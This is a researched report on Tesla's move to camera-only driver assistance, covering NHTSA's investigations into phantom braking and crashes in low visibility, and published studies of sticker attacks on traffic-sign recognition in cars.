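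Jesse Levinson, co-founder of the robotaxi company Zoox, gave a practical version of this reply, reported in *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*. He agreed that more sensors bring more work and noise, but thought the problems could be solved and the benefit was worth the trouble. Karpathy's later reasons, in the same article, were largely about engineering effort. He said each extra sensor has to be calibrated and maintained, makes the code larger, and takes attention away from vision. He predicted that other companies would eventually drop their extra sensors too.

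Weinberger, an independent researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that Tesla's justification for dropping radar made sense. In 2019 he and his colleagues had greatly improved camera-based distance estimates by converting them into lidar-style point clouds, and Karpathy said Tesla was using such a technique. Pollefeys, also an independent researcher, was more sceptical about the last step to full autonomy, saying that "making 10 times fewer mistakes is a gigantic effort."

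Musk went further in August 2025, writing in a post quoted by Teslarati that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention". He said this was why the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, couldn't drive on highways, and that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. He was wrong about the highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways around Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Waymo was defending its lidar and radar as the safest way to run robotaxis at scale, at least for now.

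### The safety ratings of 2021

Tesla began losing safety endorsements almost as soon as it removed radar. Krisher (2021) reported that Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, had withdrawn its "Top Pick" status from Model 3 and Model Y cars built after 27 April. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers, planned to remove its "Top Safety Pick Plus" award. NHTSA stopped showing check marks on its website for four features of these cars, including forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

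They acted because Tesla had changed the hardware behind features they had already endorsed, although no camera-only car had failed a test. However, until it could send out updates, Tesla shipped the cars with Autosteer, its lane-centring feature, limited to 75 mph and with a longer minimum following distance.

Safety organisations soon tested and approved the camera-only features, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Removing Ultrasonic Sensors in Move to Vision Only*. Tesla later said, in a statement quoted by CarsGuide, that camera-only versions of both models had "maintained or improved" their active safety ratings in the United States and Europe and did better at braking for pedestrians.

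Those ratings are evidence that the cameras detect obstacles well enough to brake for them in a test. But such tests mostly put a dummy or a mock vehicle in the car's path, so they measure missed detections. They provide little evidence about how often a car brakes for nothing over thousands of miles of motorway.

### Investigation PE22002

Complaints about this, which drivers called phantom braking, began to build up at NHTSA in November 2021. The agency had 99 complaints by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened investigation PE22002 into an estimated 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It closed the case on 29 June 2026. The closing document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), reports 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla, or about 25,900 in total after removing duplicates.

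Tesla received about 37 complaints for every 1,000 cars, but a much smaller share of owners may have made them. NHTSA also lists 3,547 distinct vehicles. If that figure covers all the reports, they came from about one car in 200, with an average of seven reports per car.

In a typical complaint, the car was travelling at highway speed with adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD engaged when it lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. The driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane and usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Many drivers described sunshine and shadows on the road. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a complete stop. NHTSA identified no collisions. It treated the fault as separate from automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not cruise control is on and gives audible and visual warnings when it intervenes.

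Such braking ranges from mild to very hard. Losing 10 mph in three seconds means decelerating at 1.5 m/s², while losing 20 mph in one second means 8.9 m/s², close to the most that tyres can manage on dry tarmac. The danger depends mainly on the driver behind. If that driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then slows in the same way, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds, which is about 13 m for a loss of 20 mph. At 70 mph, a driver keeping a two-second gap starts with 63 m and still has about 50 m left. A driver following half a second behind starts with 16 m and has only about 2 m left. This supports NHTSA's judgement that the demonstrated hazard was low, but safety also depended partly on other drivers keeping their distance.

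Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 aimed at unexpected slowing. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gave this decline as one of the agency's reasons for closing the case.

The two updates probably don't explain the whole decline. If the yearly figures count complaints to the agency, about 800 of the 1,182 arrived between the opening of the case and the end of 2023, most of them after the updates. Some of these may describe earlier events, and Tesla kept changing its software in later years. Owners may also have stopped using the feature, or stopped complaining about a fault NHTSA already knew about. As with the Summon case, NHTSA said that closing the investigation was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

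### Did removing radar cause the braking?

NHTSA wrote that Tesla's complaint and field data showed some behaviour that "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. It noted the match in timing but did not write that the change caused the braking, and it published no rates for cars with and without radar.

The shadows are the best clue that the cameras were at fault. A shadow changes a camera's image but reflects no radio waves, so it can't appear to radar as an obstacle. In a system that brakes only when both camera and radar detect an obstacle, as the Culver City car did, the radar would often have prevented this kind of error. Removing the radar could produce new false braking even if the cameras were no worse than before.

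But bridges cast shadows and also cause false radar returns, so a driver who reports braking in the shadow of an overpass could be describing a camera error or a radar error. Most people also drive mainly in daylight, so many complaints would mention sunshine whatever the cause. Some of the slowing may not have involved a false detection. According to the *Autosteer* chapter of the current Model 3 manual, the car slows down when it is moving much faster than traffic in the next lane, and limits itself to 45 mph if it cannot detect the speed limit. A driver looking at an empty lane might well report either as phantom braking. The 2021 software may have followed different rules, but it also slowed the car for reasons other than an obstacle.

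NHTSA noted that complaints rose and fell with public events, including a 2021 Tesla recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation. The increase from 99 to 314 complaints in under seven weeks may therefore be due more to publicity than to any change in the cars. Complaints prompted by publicity can still be accurate, since a driver may have put up with the braking for months before learning where to report it, but they are a poor measure of when the problem started.

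The most direct testimony against Tesla comes from people who worked on the change. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which former employees recalled that some engineers were "aghast" and tried to talk Musk out of it. Tesla also disabled the radar in cars already on the road. Nearly a dozen people, including former employees, test drivers and safety officials, said that crashes, near misses and other mistakes increased afterwards. Their accounts deserve weight because some of these people had inside knowledge, but they gave no rates, and some spoke anonymously.

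Tesla could settle much of this with its own records. When it switched off a car's radar by software, the body and cameras stayed the same, and often the driver did too. Tesla could compare the car's unexpected slowdowns per thousand miles in the weeks before and after the change, though any other changes in the same update would make the result less clear. It could also compare countries, because cars sold outside North America kept their radar for longer, as Motor Authority reported. NHTSA asked Tesla for data on the physical details of the braking in May 2022 and July 2024, but its closing document includes no such comparison.

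### False braking in cars with radar

Karpathy's account shows that Tesla's radar-equipped cars also braked falsely, especially at bridges. So did cars from other makers. In February 2022, the same month it opened the Tesla case, NHTSA began investigating the Honda Accord and CR-V, whose automatic emergency braking combines a camera with a radar. Owners complained of hard braking with nothing in the way, and a few reported collisions with minor injuries. The Tesla case never went beyond the first stage, but in April 2024 the agency raised the Honda case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, and widened it to about three million cars.

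The Honda case shows that phantom braking is not peculiar to cameras and that adding a radar is not enough to prevent it. The comparison does not show that Honda's system is worse than Tesla's, however. The Honda complaints concern emergency braking, which NHTSA explicitly left out of the Tesla case, and a sudden emergency stop is more likely to cause a rear-end crash than the loss of 10 or 20 mph. Complaint counts also depend on how many cars were on the road and how much their owners used the feature.

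Cars with radar can also fail to brake when they should. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, which relies on radar as well as cameras. The crashes resemble the stationary-vehicle cases that Karpathy cited as evidence against radar, although how a car responds in such cases depends heavily on how the carmaker's software treats the radar's detections.

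### Two Teslas stopped on motorways

Two deaths in October 2025 raised the possibility of a much more dangerous kind of false braking. At about 9.25 pm on 6 October, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry driver tried to avoid it but hit it from behind and pushed it into another lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The Florida Highway Patrol did not say why the car had stopped, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Deltona man killed when big rig strikes Tesla stopped on I-4* (2025). Just after 3 am on 31 October, a pickup truck hit another 2020 Model 3, whose driver died at the scene, on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

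Neither crash was publicly linked to driver assistance until August 2026. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the Florida crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA, using the city, month, model and a time stamp within minutes of the time police gave. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, did the same for the Arizona crash. Tesla had listed both cars at 0 mph with driver assistance "Verified Engaged". Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported that Tesla had redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain (the conditions it is meant to handle).

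The matching is convincing, and Tesla's own filings show that driver assistance was in use, but they don't show why the cars stopped. Carmakers have to report a crash if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so its reported use doesn't by itself prove that the software stopped the car.

The cause may have been false braking, or the software may have done what Tesla designed it to do when a driver stops responding. If the driver keeps ignoring warnings, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, according to the *Autosteer* chapter. Tesla's owner's manual for the 2020 Model 3 describes the same procedure. A car whose driver had fallen asleep or become ill could therefore stop in a live lane without any false detection. Electrek also raised the possibility of a medical emergency.

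Phantom braking is a weaker explanation for the crashes than it first appears, because in the complaints NHTSA examined, the cars lost some speed but did not stop. The two Model 3s were 2020 cars, which PE22002 did not cover, and Tesla built them with radar. It is unknown whether the radar was still switched on in October 2025. The crashes therefore provide no evidence about the effect of removing radar, but they show how little protection a stationary car has on a motorway, whatever made it stop.

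Tesla holds data from both cars that could identify the cause, but it did not respond to Gizmodo's questions for *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*. Owners in the United States and Australia are suing Tesla over phantom braking, and these cases may make some of its internal records public. The Australian judge has suggested appointing an independent auditor to examine Tesla's engineering systems because the company has been slow to hand over documents.

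## Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into missed detections, as opposed to the false detections in phantom braking, after four Teslas using FSD crashed in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation now covers nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars, and unlike the Summon and phantom-braking investigations, it has gone beyond the preliminary stage.

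### How fog, dust and glare spoil an image

Fog consists of water droplets, typically about a hundredth of a millimetre across, which scatter light in all directions. Between a car ahead and the camera, the droplets scatter some of the car's light out of the path and scatter daylight into it, so the car fades into the grey. If C₀ is the contrast between the car and its background close up, the contrast at distance d is

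C = C₀ · e^(−βd),

where β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast is left, which is about 3/β. In fog with 100 m visibility, a car keeps 22 percent of its contrast at 50 m, 5 percent at 100 m and 1 percent at 150 m.

Because contrast falls exponentially with distance, a better camera or network adds less range than one might expect. A network that needs 20 percent of the original contrast to detect a car can detect it at 54 m in this fog. Making the network four times as sensitive, so that it needs only 5 percent, adds 46 m. When visibility is 50 m, the same improvement adds 23 m.

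Airborne dust also scatters light and absorbs some of it, but it can appear more suddenly. A gust of wind or a lorry on a dirt verge can raise a cloud that a car at motorway speed enters within a second.

Glare causes a different problem, because it can make the range of brightness in a scene too wide for a single exposure. Each camera pixel collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, up to a limit. Suppose the limit is 10,000 electrons, and a road reflecting low sun is 1,000 times as bright as a dark car in the shade beside it. If the exposure keeps the road just within the limit, each pixel showing the car collects about 10 electrons, with a random variation of about 3. If the camera exposes for the car instead, the road turns solid white and anything equally bright on it disappears. Car cameras can combine long and short exposures to avoid this.

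But sunlight also scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the windscreen, which adds stray light across the whole picture. If the stray light adds 500 electrons to every pixel, that number varies randomly by about 22, which is more than the whole signal from the dark car. Software can subtract the average but not the random variation.

Scholtes and Eckstein found that fog and dust hardly affect car radar. Radar waves are hundreds of times longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog almost undisturbed. Sun glare doesn't affect radar because it receives radio waves, not light. In fog, radar would help most with detecting moving vehicles ahead, since its software often discards stationary objects.

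### Why a camera-only car must check its own cameras

When a network detects no vehicle ahead, its output is the same whether the road is empty or fog is hiding a lorry. Without other information, the planner will maintain the car's speed in both cases. A car that relies on cameras therefore needs degradation detection, software that checks whether the images are still good enough to drive by and warns the driver if they are not.

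Software that checks for degraded camera images can look for washed-out contrast, blur or patches of solid white. It can also check whether lane markings fade out closer to the car than they should. Alternatively, engineers can train a network on images labelled clear or degraded, but that network may misjudge conditions that were rare in its training data.

The software must warn the driver about the fog itself, before it detects any obstacle. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes moderately needs 135 m to stop. In fog with 100 m visibility, an obstacle is practically invisible at that distance. To stop within 100 m, the car would have to slow to 25 m/s (90 km/h), and to stop within 50 m, to about 16 m/s (58 km/h).

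Fog also impairs both the camera and the driver who is meant to back it up, since both depend on visible light. The driver can at least recognise fog and slow down, and can pull down the visor in low sun. When Teslas had radar, it provided another check on the camera, because a vehicle that the radar tracked but the camera missed was a sign that something was wrong. Tesla introduced degradation detection in mid-2021, as it began switching to cameras alone, and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

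### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. It covers an estimated 2,410,002 Teslas from model years 2016 to 2024 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). One crash killed a pedestrian, and one other involved a reported injury. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that it was in Rimrock, Arizona, about 100 miles north of Phoenix.

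Three weeks later NHTSA sent Tesla its first questions in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). The request described glare, fog and dust as "relatively common" and suggested that drivers might not realise they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. In a level 2 car the driver decides whether it is too foggy for FSD, which is reasonable only if the driver knows roughly how much fog the cameras can work in.

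The preliminary stage ended on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reported that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA did not say how many additional crashes there were, or whether its count of nine included them.

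In the additional crashes, the system failed to detect either the vehicle ahead or the poor visibility. This is more serious than a late warning alone, which would do little harm if the cameras still detected the traffic ahead. Both failures would be expected together if both kinds of detection depend on the same images, though NHTSA did not publish an analysis of the cause.

Tesla submitted its report on the Rimrock crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. The crash probably prompted the update, since the closing document also mentions updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. An earlier warning might affect a crash without preventing it, and the figure implies that the update would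 not have affected the other six.

NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, the same day. The opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raises the estimated number of cars to 3,203,754 by adding newer model years. It also states that the available data suggest degradation detection fails "both as originally deployed and later updated". NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

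NHTSA narrowed the defect it was investigating. In 2024 it asked whether FSD detected poor visibility and responded properly, including in how the car drove. By March 2026 the alleged defect was a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. Tesla could try to remedy this with better warnings alone, without improving the cameras' range in fog or adding a sensor. According to Fortune, Tesla had already recalled FSD twice under pressure from NHTSA, once for rolling slowly through stop signs and once for breaking other traffic laws, and both times planned to fix it with online updates.

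The nine crashes are weak evidence of how risky FSD is in fog compared with an ordinary driver, since people also crash in fog and low sun. A comparison would need the number of miles driven with FSD in poor visibility. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not separate foggy miles from clear ones. Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

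Much of what Tesla has told NHTSA is secret. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), from August 2025, records that one response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. In December 2025 Tesla requested confidentiality for marked data on 22 incidents, and in March 2026 it did the same for data on eight incidents. As in the Summon case, it argued that competitors could profit from the material. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot check Tesla's claim about three of the nine crashes.

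### The document titled "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 numbered requests, some with dozens of parts. The fourth concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the preliminary stage. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system in all nine crashes. The agency asked for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind the document, and asked Tesla to explain how it relates to any design changes.

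The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says it "almost certainly" contains a Tesla analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. That guess may be right, and NHTSA's description makes it more likely. But the title would also fit a list of old cases in which radar helped, or one engineer's proposal that colleagues had good reasons to reject. Even an analysis that favoured radar in fog would not settle whether radar made the cars safer overall, because Tesla argued for removing it largely because of false braking in clear weather.

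In private messages that Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, published in 2025, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He added that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar would probably make the car less safe. Lambert told him that high-resolution radars were already available, but Musk did not respond to that point.

The answers to some of NHTSA's other requests could be more informative than the document with the striking title. The agency asked for the maximum distance at which each version of the system since 2020 could detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately each version measured relative speed in those conditions. Tesla began removing radar in 2021, so a full answer would show how the system performed with and without it in the same conditions. NHTSA also asked for tests in poor visibility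 from before and after the change.

NHTSA has also asked Tesla to state the time from when fog or glare comes into view to when the software recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to when FSD switches itself off. If recognition took two seconds, for example, and the alert came a second later, a car moving at 30 m/s would travel 90 m before the driver began to react.

The agency also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each implies that the system can do more than it can. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video about the system's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed these statements would have little reason to take over when visibility was poor.

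Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond fully. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", individual crashes and design changes. NHTSA agreed the next day and extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a recall. Tesla's answers do not appear to be public and may never be, given its earlier requests for confidentiality.

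### What "direct photon counting" can mean

Tesla's public answer to glare is a feature it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA's summary of the company's statements, including those on an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described the feature as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes. The investor newsletter *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (investanswers, 2025) summarised the claim more broadly, as covering fog, glare and complete darkness.

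In physics, a photon-counting detector registers particles of light one by one, which requires a special sensor that a software update cannot add to an ordinary camera. Tesla probably uses the term for something simpler, because NHTSA calls the feature an update and asks which existing hardware versions can use it. Most likely, the neural network now receives the camera's raw readings instead of a processed image.

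In an ordinary camera, photons release electrons in each pixel, and a converter turns the accumulated charge into a number. This number is roughly proportional to the photons that arrived, so one can loosely call it a photon count. An image processor then adjusts colours, smooths out noise and compresses the brightness range to make a picture that looks good to people. If the raw readings have 4,096 levels and the finished picture has 256, an average of 16 raw levels merge into one. A white lorry with a reading of 3,900 could then vanish against a bright sky at 3,910, while a network given the raw readings could still distinguish the two.

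Raw readings can therefore help a good deal with moderate glare, and somewhat with fog, where the remaining contrast may be too faint to survive processing. They cannot recover what the sensor never recorded, and a pixel that has reached its limit gives the same maximum reading for the lorry and the sky. Raw readings also contain the random variation caused by scattered sunlight. Fog weakens contrast before the light reaches the lens, so each improvement in sensitivity adds only a limited distance. Tesla's claim that the feature eliminates the degradation is too strong if the company means all glare.

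NHTSA has asked for the tests behind the claim, and for Tesla's assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash. It also asked whether Tesla changed the thresholds for its visibility warnings when it introduced the feature. Tesla could justify warning less often if the cameras work better in glare, but raising the threshold could leave drivers worse off if the improvement is small.

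### Why designers quieten a warning

A useful warning of bad visibility is hard to design because good visibility is much more common, so even a quite good detector can give mostly false warnings. For example, if 100 out of 100,000 short stretches of driving have badly degraded vision, a detector that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly gives a warning on 1 percent of the rest would produce 95 true warnings and 999 false ones. About ten out of eleven warnings would be wrong.

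The designer can raise the threshold to make the detector quieter. The table continues the invented example with two higher thresholds.

| Threshold | True warnings | Missed cases | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Medium | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |
| High | 40 | 60 | 10 | 80% |

The high threshold misses twelve times as many dangerous stretches as the low one, but it seems far better to a driver, because the car gives 50 warnings instead of 1,094 and most of the 50 are right. Drivers notice every false warning and complain, but they usually don't notice a missing warning unless something is in the road. A company that relies on complaints will therefore tend to raise the threshold.

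Overall accuracy is just as misleading. The detector with the low threshold is right on 99.0 percent of stretches, and the one with the high threshold on 99.93 percent. A detector that never gave a warning would be right on 99.9 percent, more than the detector with the medium threshold. A single accuracy figure from Tesla would therefore be nearly worthless, and NHTSA asked for all four counts: true warnings, false warnings, missed cases and cases where the system correctly gave no warning. It requested these counts for both of Tesla's visibility detectors, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", along with the detectors' thresholds and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data. These questions suggest that both detectors are trained networks.

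A detector that warns less often can also be safer, because drivers learn to ignore warnings if most are false. If drivers acted on only half the warnings from the low-threshold detector but nine in ten from the medium-threshold one, they would respond to about 48 of the 100 dangerous stretches with the first and 63 with the second. The best threshold depends on how drivers behave, which has to be measured.

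A designer can also leave the threshold alone and make the warning less intrusive. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A yellow alert is defensible if the car uses it for mild cases and keeps red for those where the driver must take over at once. Removing the chime is harder to defend, because a driver watching the road, as Tesla requires, may miss a silent change on the screen, and a driver who has stopped paying attention probably will. NHTSA asked what led to the change, whether Tesla had studied its effect on drivers' ability to step in, and whether drivers can swipe such alerts away.

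Complaints about phantom braking may also have led Tesla to make changes that caused its system to miss more real hazards. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless slowing in poor visibility, and to state whether the system then missed more hazards. There is no public evidence that it did. But the risk is real, because a patch of glare can be either a reason to slow down or a false alarm, and a network trained to ignore false alarms may also ignore glare that should make the car slow down.

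Testing for this is slow because the dangerous cases are rare. On Tesla's April 2025 earnings call, an executive said critical interventions in the Austin robotaxi tests were so infrequent that "you can't easily know whether you are improving or regressing", according to Electrek's transcript. Tesla's internal documents on degradation detection often use the term "regressions", which NHTSA has asked the company to define. In software engineering, it usually means that a new version does worse at something an older version did well. If 100 stretches in 100,000 are degraded, a test fleet could drive a long way before such a decline became visible, so engineers need recordings of fog, glare and dust to test each version on the same cases.

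Engineers can ease the trade-off by using information from outside the image. If 10,000 of the 100,000 stretches were foggy, the original detector would give 9,500 true warnings and 900 false ones, so more than nine in ten warnings would be right. A car could lower its threshold when fog is forecast, or when the time and its heading show it is driving into a low sun. This would not help with a sudden cloud of dust.

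The car can also slow down as visibility falls, without waiting for the driver to respond. This gives the cameras and the driver more time, but if the software misjudges the visibility, the driver behind will experience the slowdown as phantom braking. Tesla may have taken this approach in FSD version 15. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) reports that the November 2026 release adjusted speed control for bad weather, but the article is AI-generated and names no source for this.

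## Altered traffic signs tested on production cars

People can alter a traffic sign to make a car's software read the wrong speed limit or miss a stop sign, even with clean cameras in clear weather. Researchers have done this many times with their own neural networks, but much less often with cars on sale to the public.

A car without a camera that reads signs can get the speed limit only from a stored map or from its driver. A map can be out of date and may lack temporary limits at roadworks, so the camera adds useful information. But it can fail in simple ways, for example if something covers the sensor or the sign (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). Some cars only display the sign to the driver, others can pass the limit to cruise control, and a driverless car has to act on signs itself. The same misreading could therefore put a wrong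 number on a dashboard or make a car brake hard on a motorway.

### Stickers, tape and cropped pictures

For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their own network misread it as a different sign, which they had chosen in advance, in all the laboratory images and in 84.8 percent of the video frames filmed from a moving car. In 2020 the security company McAfee showed that a short strip of tape made the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. Cruise control would then start accelerating towards 85.

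The McAfee result applied to old equipment and narrow circumstances. The car sped up only when the driver first switched on cruise control, and in a few tests the tape did not fool a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, added that cruise control also responds to the car ahead, so the tape could not make a Tesla drive into stopped traffic. McAfee called the work "highly academic".

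Eykholt and colleagues attacked a classifier, a network that names the sign in a picture already cropped around it. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors on the photographs and videos from the sticker experiments. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the photographs and detected those in the videos about as well as ordinary ones.

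Lu and colleagues thought the cropping had made the attack look stronger than it was. The classifier received images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and cropping and resizing a sign removes much of the effect of distance and viewing angle. A detector draws its boxes less exactly, so the pattern shifts within the box and the network also sees some of the surroundings. They concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector. Eykholt and colleagues report that they soon extended their method to YOLO, one of the two detectors in question, although YOLO is a publicly available detector rather than the system inside a production car.

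### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four vehicle models from leading brands on the American market. They estimated that their tests covered at least 33.2 percent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They used patterns from three published attack methods and tested with stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Some patterns were meant to hide a real sign, and others to make the car report a sign that was not there.

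Wang and colleagues had no access to the networks inside the cars, so they designed the patterns to fool two research detectors and relied on transfer, the tendency of a pattern that fools one network to fool another. The Tencent researchers who attacked Tesla's wipers had an easier task because they could read the car's score after every trial. Wang's team drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination of car, sign, method and source network.

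Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, and both were attacks on the same car's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent when patterns made for one research network were tested on another.

Three passes are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. A pattern that fooled a car on one pass in three would still fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time, so a few of the 28 may not be complete failures. But all 84 passes failed. If the patterns worked even one time in ten, and the passes were independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 7,000.

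Wang and colleagues found evidence that 12 of 13 car brands used only cameras to read signs, so stored maps probably do not explain why the cars resisted the altered signs. After the McAfee test, Mobileye replied that autonomous vehicles would use crowd-sourced maps as well as sensing, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Tape trick seen as showing hurdles*. A map that gives a limit of 35 mph would show that a reading of 85 was wrong.

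Most of the attacks in the experiment did nothing. UC Irvine (2025), where several of the researchers work, gave a one-sided summary when it announced the study with a warning that such attacks could make cars ignore signs, speed or brake without reason. The one vulnerable stop-sign function is still a serious finding, because a carmaker may sell the same software in many cars. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers but did not publish which car had the vulnerability. They added a fifth model, which they had not tested, to their public list so that readers could not identify the car.

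### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues found that the software in three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least 60 seconds. The software normally clears the sign from memory when the car passes it.

Designers have good reason to add such a memory, because a roadside sign leaves a forward camera's view before the car reaches it. If the camera sees 25° to each side and the sign stands 3 m to the right of the camera's path, the sign leaves the picture 6.4 m before the car reaches it. Without memory, the car would have no record of a stop sign just before it had to stop. A lorry in the next lane can also briefly block the camera's view.

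The car remembers a sign after a single correct detection. This makes hiding a sign much harder, because the pattern has to work during the whole approach, but it makes creating a false sign much easier, because the sign has to fool the software only once.

Suppose the software looks for the sign at n separate moments, the attack works with probability p at each of them, and the moments are independent. Hiding succeeds only if the attack works every time:

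P(hidden) = pⁿ.

A false sign fails to appear only if the attack fails every time, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success at each moment (p) | Hiding, 5 moments | Hiding, 20 moments | False sign, 5 moments | False sign, 20 moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 41% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 3% | almost 0 | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
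| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With 20 moments, an attack that hides the sign 90 percent of the time at each moment keeps it hidden for the whole approach only 12 percent of the time. A false sign that works 10 percent of the time at each moment appears on 88 percent of approaches. Wang and colleagues used two to five moments in their calculations and also found a large difference between the two attacks' success rates, about 94 percentage points for five moments and p = 0.5, as the table shows.

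By this calculation, the sticker experiment looks much less alarming. If the classifier had read the stop sign correctly in the 15.2 percent of frames where the attack failed, and the frames were independent, a car that remembered a single correct reading would have missed the sign on only about 4 percent of 20-frame approaches.

But real video frames are not independent. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If 20 frames are equivalent to only four independent ones, the chance of hiding the sign at p = 0.9 rises from 12 to 66 percent, and the chance of a false sign at p = 0.1 falls from 88 to 34 percent. Memory still makes it easier to create a false sign than to hide a real one, but the difference is much smaller.

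An attack's chance of success also changes with distance. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans 25 pixels at 30 m, and a 10 cm sticker on it spans only about three. At that distance, the network may detect little more than a red octagon and recognise it as a stop sign. The system may then store the sign before the car is close enough for the stickers to appear sharply and affect recognition.

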